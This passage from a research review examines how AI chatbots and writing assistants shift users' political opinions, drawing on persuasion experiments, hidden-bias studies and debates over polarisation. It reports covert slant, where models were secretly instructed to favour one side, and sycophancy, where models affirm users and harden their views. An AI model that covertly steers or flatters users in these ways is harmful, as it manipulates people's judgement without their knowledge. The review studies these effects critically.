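One likely reason for the difference is that American voters had already heard nearly everything about Trump and very little about psychedelics. Earlier research on campaigns, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. If the same holds for assistants, they would have the most influence on questions that few people have thought about, such as a methane tax, and the least on the questions that dominate elections.

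*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, covers both how persuasive chatbots are and how few people would volunteer for a six-minute conversation with one. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

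The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. About $200 produced 55 conversations. When they offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. To compare costs, they calculated

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change sides.

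A conversation with someone recruited through the unpaid advertisement cost $3.68. If it had the 5-point lasting effect from the experiment, each persuaded voter would cost $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. The cheapest way of recruiting people reduced this to $48. Showing a video advertisement to one person cost 5 cents. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would have only 1% of its experimental effect outside a survey, so each persuaded voter would cost $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

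This comparison is lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their effect in the real world and chatbots keep all of theirs. They chose the lowest of 12 experts' estimates for advertisements. The median estimate was 14%, which would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7 per voter. The finding about recruitment is more reliable because it is based on what people did when they saw the invitation.

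Newer models now outperform advertisements on the part of persuasion that surveys can measure. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. These figures measure the change in the share of people who support the policy, so they aren't comparable with points on Hackenburg's agreement scale.

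In the same research, telling models to use facts and evidence gave no overall advantage. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from about 20 points to 11. Adding more facts therefore doesn't reliably make a chatbot more persuasive, even if it did for the models in the *Science* study.

Chen, Kalla and Le also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. Such a difference could make small effects add up in one direction. But each participant heard the case against their own view, so the two sets of arguments reached different people. The difference may arise simply because conservatives who do paid surveys are easier to move on the minimum wage and college tuition than liberals are.

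### Signing a petition

Getting people to act on an opinion matters more to public debate than shifting their private agreement by a few points. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. In the first experiment, people the models tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

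The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

A conversation could therefore lead the dairy farmer who already favours a methane tax to sign a petition without changing her view of the tax. But an online petition is an easy and fairly discreet way to express an opinion. Signing one doesn't require her to face the neighbour who lends her machinery, so these results are weak evidence about whether she would speak at the cooperative.

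### When the assistant seems to be on the other side

Most of these experiments took place before Americans had firm opinions about the politics of chatbots. Such opinions may now be forming. Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and some left-wing organisers have urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how persuasive a model is when people suspect it of favouring the other party.

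The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Beforehand, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Trump's inaugural fund.

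Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, so the reduction in persuasion was

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%.

The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. A general statement that AI systems can be biased, which didn't mention a party, had no detectable effect. Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned the belief, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

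The 28% may be an underestimate. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so the 1.20 points are a change between two ratings, with no comparison to people who had no conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed a mistaken belief, and some would probably have expressed it less strongly the second time anyway. If so, ChatGPT caused only part of the 1.20-point change, and the warning removed more than 28% of that part.

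People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more during the conversation. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, which could matter more over time than the weaker effect of a single conversation.

Because Altman has given money to both sides, DiGiuseppe and Robison could truthfully present the same company to supporters of either party as an opponent. An assistant could therefore become a partisan symbol even if its answers stayed the same. This would make it less persuasive to the other side, though most of the effect survived in this experiment. It might also change what users infer about public opinion. A Republican who regards ChatGPT as a Democratic product may take "most people accept this" to mean that most Democrats accept it.

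People also become more resistant when they know that a chatbot has been told to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing some British participants the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation reduced persuasion. But participants in Lin's study still shifted their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Someone who asks an ordinary assistant about rent control gets no such notice because nobody has told it to persuade, but its answer may still influence them.

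### Paid attention and conversations people choose

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks fears of mass persuasion are exaggerated. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that deeply held political views are hard to change and that messages compete for scarce attention. People also find reasons to dismiss sources they distrust, as they do with politicians and newspapers. The participants in the *Science* study were paid to talk to a chatbot, and Simon doubts that others would engage with one the same way.

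Evidence from campaign advertising supports him. Vargiu and Nai estimate its realistic effect at less than one percentage point of the vote, far below its effect in surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the difficulty of getting people into long political discussions a critical bottleneck, and the response to Chen's advertisements on Meta illustrates this difficulty.

A campaign's chatbot is hard to use at scale because it has to attract users. People already use AI assistants, sometimes to talk about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their research on debaters. But having users helps less with holding their attention. Someone who asks about inheritance tax to settle an argument over dinner may read two sentences and put the phone away, and the assistant has no instruction to keep arguing.

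In an election, the two sides' advertisements partly offset each other's effects. Assistants from rival companies often lean the same way, so they would offset each other less, though their users would still hear from friends, employers and the news.

The effect of AI persuasion on average public opinion depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose one adult in ten had a persuasive conversation about a carbon tax, each person's agreement rose by 10 points, and 40% of that effect remained after a month. Average agreement across all adults would then be 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.4 points higher, a change few polls could detect. Ordinary answers would probably affect each person less, but they could reach more people, and do so repeatedly. No experiment discussed here shows whether repeated small effects accumulate or whether people stop responding.

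Simon's case is strongest against the idea that chatbots will soon swing elections. He worries more that governments and the media will lose public trust by using AI carelessly. Which opinions people consider reasonable could change over many years without deciding any election, so his argument counts against a rapid shift more than a gradual one.

### Agreement and beliefs about other people

These experiments mostly recorded whether people agreed with a position, preferred a candidate or took an action. They were not designed to measure whether participants came to think an opinion was more common or that others would tolerate it.

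The *Science* study came close to testing whether a model can change how popular people think a position is. One of its eight persuasion strategies was for the model to show that other people, especially people similar or important to the participant, agreed with the position. A participant who heard that most people in his line of work supported a policy might well have revised his estimate of its popularity. But the study used the strategy to change his own opinion, and measured that instead.

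The upper bound from persuasion experiments therefore applies only to personal attitudes. Beliefs about other people can change when attitudes don't, as they did among British listeners who heard a journalist challenge Tommy Robinson. Researchers who measured only agreement would have found that the interview had no effect.

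## What ordinary answers and writing help do to users' opinions

People usually ask an assistant for information or help with writing, such as explaining what a general strike is or finishing a paragraph, and any effect on their opinions is a by-product. In some experiments on this everyday use, people use an ordinary model, so the results reflect whatever slant it already has. In others, researchers secretly tell the model to favour one side. Those results indicate how far a strong slant could move people, but commercial assistants may not have such a strong slant.

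### A strike, a student protest and Wikipedia

For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about two events that few people know well. One was the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 people stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

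Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read summaries that the model wrote from a set of opinions the researchers gave it, liberal for one group and conservative for the other. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

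| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers 0.1 points to the left of Wikipedia's readers on a scale that spans four points, which is equivalent to 2.5 points out of 100. The effect was small, but it was about half as large as the effect of deliberate liberal framing, even though nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone.

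The result is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a result that appears only when everyone is pooled needs to be replicated. The liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives.

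The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-4o moved its readers left or Wikipedia moved its readers right. Both events also had left-wing protagonists, so a model that tends to write sympathetically about any protesters would look liberal on this test. Shu and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that GPT-4o also produced liberal framings of anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even without the instruction to write as a historian. But they didn't test those summaries on readers.

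### The same research with a search engine

People who don't ask an assistant usually look for answers somewhere else, so an assistant's effect on public opinion depends on how its answers differ from what its users would otherwise have read.

Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British voters to measure how many consulted chatbots before the 2024 election, and also ran trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants each researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral, and the rest used a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about all four subjects on a seven-point scale before and after their research, so the two subjects they hadn't researched served as a baseline.

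Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the others.

Participants also rated progressive and conservative opinions on the same subjects. After researching a subject, they agreed more with the progressive opinions and less with the conservative ones, but again the change was about the same for chatbots and search engines. Because search users shifted too, the change may reflect the facts people found, the material available online or the researchers' choice of statements, rather than slanted chatbots. The estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a small additional effect from chatbots, so it doesn't contradict the history experiment.

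In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to flatter participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This is surprising, given how much models changed people's minds in experiments on deliberate persuasion. One likely reason is that these participants had a research task, in which they could steer the conversation with their own questions and rated specific claims rather than a policy the model was promoting.

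The comparison with search engines is getting harder to make because many now place an AI-written summary above the links. Luettgau and colleagues also tested models that could not search the web.

Users' own reports are less reassuring. In the survey, 47% of those who had used chatbots for political information said the chatbots had influenced their perspective. Of those, 63% described the influence as liberal and 37% as conservative. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the survey did not compare chatbots with search.

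### Deliberative polls as a standard for acceptable influence

A conversation about a tax may change someone's opinion for the better, for example by teaching her how the tax works. It is hard to distinguish this from undue influence without first deciding which opinion is right. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid that decision by comparing chatbots with a process that many people already consider fair.

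The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials and bring them together in small groups. The participants discuss the issues and question experts who disagree with one another, then take the poll again. The change in their answers is meant to indicate what the public would think if it had time to consider a question properly. People who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a legitimate way to change someone's mind.

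Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered voting rules, energy, taxes, benefits and the behaviour of chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of the proposals, with the model acting as a discussion partner. The rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers calculated

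change = average support afterwards − average support beforehand

for both the conversations and the original poll, and tested whether the two changes were correlated. If the poll had made citizens keener on ranked-choice voting, for example, a conversation with a model should do so too.

Changes in participants' opinions after the conversations were positively correlated with changes in the polls, both for proposals about American politics and for those about chatbots. People who had talked about travel showed no such correlation. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much better than others. This similarity is evidence for the second premise, that assistants treat opinions in similar ways, and it comes from users rather than from the models' text.

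Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence is broadly desirable. Whether they are right depends on why that influence resembles the influence of deliberative polls. Experts choose the briefing materials for these polls, and language models learn from a great deal of expert writing. If experts lean to one side, both processes could pass on that lean, and the correlation would be just as strong. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a model that moved people three times as far as the poll on every proposal would still correlate perfectly with it.

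Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of briefing materials carries some bias, and that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll does, so they don't recommend training models to reproduce poll results. They had to leave out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but hardly changed in the conversations. Opinions overall spread out slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the group that talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a model may agree with a user where a fellow citizen would object.

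A deliberative poll also puts people in a room with others who hold opposing views. A participant may still oppose a carbon tax afterward but know that the pleasant woman across the table supports it. An assistant can explain her arguments, but it doesn't show the user that someone like her believes them.

### Chatbots with a hidden party line

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether users would follow a chatbot's political bias. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each use a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal or conservative, while a control version had no such bias. Participants knew only that they would be using AI.

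In the first task, participants learned about obscure subjects. Two of these, covenant marriage (a form that is harder to dissolve) and acting alone in foreign policy, usually appeal to conservatives. The other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law), usually appeal to liberals. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

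Among members of both parties, the conservative chatbot reduced support for the liberal subjects compared with the neutral chatbot, and the liberal chatbot reduced support for the conservative subjects. On the liberal subjects, however, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had also moved both Republicans and Democrats in a liberal direction. That shift may reflect slant in the unmodified model, or people may simply have approved of a wildlife law once they knew what it was. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations because, as in the history experiment, every group received information.

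In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four services. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final version. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget for people whose chatbot had the opposite politics.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
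|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

Not all of these changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group, but the changes to education did in both parties. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so the task was more like asking for advice than looking something up. An imaginary budget is also easy to revise because the changes don't affect anyone.

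The experiment was small and used a now-old model with a deliberately strong bias. Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate change in opinion, not whether it lasted. The results are better evidence that users will accept a slanted explanation of an unfamiliar subject than of how much a current assistant changes their politics.

### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Email programs and word processors now offer to complete their users' sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether such suggestions affect opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

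People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in their posts as the control group, who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant was biased in favour of social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Participants did most of the writing themselves, and on average wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

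Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers extended this work to more political subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote an essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received AI suggestions in favour of testing as they wrote, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments beforehand but got no suggestions.

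Participants who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, notes that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who didn't accept any suggested words. These people weren't a random group, since they chose to reject the suggestions. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so people who disagreed were probably overrepresented in this group, which makes the shift harder to dismiss.

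The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. This comparison separates the effect of writing with the AI from that of learning its arguments. Unlike a list, which a person can skim, a suggestion appears just as the writer is deciding what to say next.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded the participants' opinions weeks earlier. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI continued with a claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. AI users' opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's didn't.

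Half a point on this scale equals about 12 points out of 100, roughly five times the effect of the default history summaries. It is close to the effect GPT-4.5 had in the persuasion experiments, in conversations that lasted several minutes. But the suggestions were far more one-sided than those in ordinary software, and the comparison group received no information, so the result is weak evidence of how much a normal email assistant changes anyone's views.

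Participants who learned that the assistant was biased, either beforehand or immediately afterwards, shifted their opinions as much as those who received no warning. About three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. In Fisher's study, about half of the participants with a biased chatbot recognised the bias. They seemed to be influenced as much as the rest, but that sample was too small to be sure.

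DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings reduced persuasion only when they linked ChatGPT to the party the user opposed. People may resist an opponent more readily than they correct for bias, since someone who knows that a suggestion is biased still has to work out what an unbiased one would be.

### How opinions can move without an argument

One explanation is that an assistant selects and frames facts. A summary of the Seattle strike can begin with the workers' wages or with the disruption to the city, and both versions may be true. Fisher and colleagues looked for this in the city budget conversations. They had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques and themes in each one, and checked a sample of the labels by hand. The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used similar techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different themes. The conservative chatbot's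 messages stressed safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal chatbot's messages stressed fairness and vulnerable residents.

Such framing is hard for a user to notice or a fact-checker to correct, because no single sentence is wrong. It also affects which opinions seem reasonable. Cutting police funding looks reckless if a budget discussion is about safety, but it may look like a sensible way to pay for schools if the discussion is about fairness.

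Writing a view oneself seems to have an additional effect. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons. People may change their opinion to make it consistent with what they have just written (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own text, much as they would infer a stranger's (self-perception). Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey (biased scanning). The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

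People who rejected every suggestion may still have adopted the AI's ideas without its words, so the shift in their opinions isn't clear evidence of biased scanning. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. They found that writers often began to evaluate a suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say, then developed the suggested idea in their own words. Topics raised by a suggestion were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had directly accepted. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

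Jakesch and colleagues have another reason to doubt that people were simply persuaded by good arguments. The researchers would have expected persuasion to build up gradually, but posts written with a biased assistant differed from the control group's from the first sentence. This isn't conclusive, because one striking suggestion can change the opening of a post.

Both framing and writing should matter most where people start with weak opinions. Shu and colleagues chose little-known events for this reason. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, says in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that they would probably have found nothing if they had used the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Fisher's experiment, the results were the same among people who had known nothing about the subjects, so the chatbots helped to form opinions as well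 as change them. The death penalty fits this explanation less well, because Americans have argued about it for decades. Perhaps writing can influence people on subjects where reading a summary would not.

### What participants were not asked

None of these experiments measured whether people changed their beliefs about what others think or will tolerate. Shu and colleagues came close by asking whether strikes are appropriate, but they asked for the reader's own judgement. Someone who reads a sympathetic account of the Seattle strike may come to favour strikes more and still expect her colleagues to despise strikers. Hewitt, Luettgau, Fisher and Williams-Ceci and their colleagues likewise recorded what participants themselves believed, supported or chose.

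The writing experiments also bear on perceived norms, because people write for others. In Jakesch's experiment, the biased assistants shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation, but their survey answers by only about a fifth of one. An assistant could therefore make an opinion look more popular than it is. Someone reading posts about social media written with an assistant that favored it would overestimate how many people liked social media, even if she had never used the assistant.

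Two other studies come closer to the question, though neither concerns politics. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, participants rated how acceptable it was for people to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots, or to tell them intimate things. They found all of these more acceptable by the end of the study, with the largest increase for sharing intimate information. However, they were rating their own approval, not what they thought others approved of. They had also just taken part in the activity they were judging, and familiarity alone may have made it seem normal.

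*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) measured both descriptive and injunctive norms about donating money. Participants chatted with a group of AI agents that seemed to belong either to their own group or to another one. Those who talked to agents from their own group believed more strongly that others donate and approve of donating, and felt more pressure to conform, than those who talked to the other group. Because the experiment compared two kinds of agents, it can't show how much either kind changed participants' initial beliefs. A group of chatbots that present themselves as peers is also a more direct source of social pressure than one assistant answering a question.

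Still, these results suggest that conversations with AI can affect perceived norms, as broadcasts, elections and court rulings did in the media research. But a summary of a 1919 strike gives readers no similar news about what the public thinks today.

### Whether small shifts accumulate

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell as saying the effects of the history summaries are modest "but could compound" in people who use chatbots often. Whether they do depends on how quickly each shift fades and whether later conversations still shift opinions.

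Suppose each conversation on a subject moves a user's opinion by *s* points, and a share *r* of any earlier shift survives until the next conversation. The total shift *S* stops growing when each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one:

*S* = *rS* + *s*, so *S* = *s* / (1 − *r*).

Repeated conversations could turn a small shift in opinion into a substantial one. If each conversation adds 2.5 points, as in the history experiment, and about 40% of a shift survives for a month, as in Hackenburg's persuasion research, then with one conversation a month the shift would level off at 2.5 / 0.6, or about 4 points. With one conversation a week, about 80% would survive from each to the next, and the shift would level off at 2.5 / 0.2, or 12.5 points.

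This calculation probably overestimates the effect, because it assumes that the fiftieth conversation moves a person as much as the first. A user who has already heard an argument probably learns less from hearing it again. In Fisher's study, the conservative chatbot did not significantly increase Republicans' support for the conservative topics, which was already high, and this suggests a similar limit. If users move towards an assistant's position and then stop, repeated conversations can bring them closer to it but not past it.

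Few people discuss the same policy with an assistant every week. Over a year, a typical user might ask once about strikes, once about fracking and several times about a landlord. That would produce small shifts on several subjects rather than a large shift on one. Together, these might still change someone's general outlook if the assistant consistently framed the subjects in a similar way, but an experiment on a single subject can't detect that.

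Some evidence suggests that a shift can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. On a nine-point scale, the average rating of the acts it tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. This further change was not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the effect as increasing over time.

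The design also makes this result hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people repeat them, even without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but first ratings of the acts in the control condition were near the middle of the scale, where such a shift would hardly show. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, so the result doesn't establish that the effects of an ordinary answer last.

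*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on repeated exposure to a biased AI, but with a very different task. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. When they worked alone, a small initial bias disappeared with practice. They then made 300 more judgements and saw the AI's response after each one. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their own judgements also became more biased. People may be more willing to defer to a machine about an uncertain impression of faces than about the death penalty.

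Television offers a closer comparison. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News, which launched in 1996, persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Viewers could watch this slanted source for hours a week over several years, yet it didn't change how most of them voted. But they knew what kind of channel it was and could avoid it. Someone who uses an assistant to write emails and look up facts has not chosen a political source, and may have less reason to discount what it tells her.

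## Whether assistants draw opinions together or drive them apart

Assistants could change public opinion in two ways, by moving the average or by changing how far apart people are. Suppose one person's support for a carbon tax is 20 out of 100 and another's is 80. Both consult an assistant whose answers reflect a position of 50, and each moves a fifth of the way towards it. They end up closer together, at 26 and 74, but their average is still 50. If the assistant's position is 40, they end up at 24 and 72, and the average also falls by two points. An assistant that flattered them both might instead push them apart, to 15 and 85.

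The fourth premise, that individual changes add up in one direction, would hold if assistants shifted the average opinion or drew people toward one position, but not if they mostly strengthened what each user already thought. In spring 2026, commentators disagreed about which was more likely.

### Why language models might favour experts

In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", a blog essay published on 3 March 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models draw opinions together. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his main claim, that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns to experts the influence that social media had shifted to ordinary people. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's argument that the models push people's sense of reality closer together.

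Part of his reasoning is that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and partisan or false answers would make their product less useful. Such answers could also damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

Williams also thinks assistants convey expert opinion better than human experts do. They can draw on encyclopaedic knowledge to answer one person's particular doubts, and they don't lose patience. Experts who try to educate the public often sound condescending, but Williams writes that language models can convey the same opinion "without such status threats" (quoted on the blog From Arse to Elbow in *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, 2026).

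Williams's best example is Grok. Elon Musk wanted a less progressive assistant, but Hvylya describes a study in which Grok's fact-checks on X roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search the web. Grok also labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. This is good evidence that an owner's politics don't fully determine a model's answers to factual questions. It is weaker evidence about values, because fact-checking can't settle questions such as how many immigrants a country should admit.

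### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March) by comparing chatbots' positions with tens of thousands of survey responses about policies and social beliefs. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

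No real users took part. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, explains the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and told half of them what to believe, based on the survey. They discussed politics with the chatbots, and he then calculated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × user's original opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position.

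By this calculation, Grok moved people towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Most people shifted slightly left or right depending on the chatbot, but hardliners on both sides became more moderate. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still moved towards the centre on average when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

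Much of this result follows from the formula alone. A simulated user becomes more moderate whenever the chatbot's position is closer to the centre than her own, and a user who starts at the end of the scale can only stay there or moderate. The analysis is useful evidence that chatbots take less extreme positions than hardliners do, even when they have information about the user, but it assumes that people will move towards those positions.

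Burn-Murdoch based the 20% weight on the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Rosen-Birch objects that those experiments tested models instructed to persuade, and that they don't support a uniform shift of 20%. He also doubts that one language model's response to another can stand in for a person changing their mind. Both objections seem right. His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is less fair, since Burn-Murdoch says his results allow for it. However, Burn-Murdoch's formula leaves out the effect that critics fear most, which is that a chatbot that shares a user's opinion could make her more extreme. The formula takes a weighted average of the user's position and the chatbot's, so the result always lies between the two.

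The location of the centre is also open to dispute. The blog From Arse to Elbow, which criticises the convergence argument from the left, points out that the largest group of Americans in Burn-Murdoch's charts sits at the left extreme. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the survey questions had been chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the people whom chatbots were said to draw away from the fringe were ordinary Democrats.

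Grok's political position also depends on how it is measured. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study judged Grok among the most left-wing models.

### Flattery and advertising

William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, expect AI assistants to drive opinions further apart. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they argue that social media companies divided people without intending to. The companies designed their products to hold attention so that they could sell advertising, and divisive posts held attention best. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks annualised revenue from them exceeded $100 million. OpenAI has promised that advertisers won't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger lies in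 the incentive to keep people talking, which favours a chatbot that agrees with them.

Assistants already flatter their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Those actions mostly concerned personal matters, but flattery can also affect political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on gun control, abortion, immigration and health care. Short conversations with a chatbot told to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot told to disagree had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased.

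The third experiment tested the effects of the chatbots' facts and praise separately. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports that one-sided facts caused most of the hardening of opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that doesn't flatter users could therefore still entrench their opinions by choosing facts that support their views.

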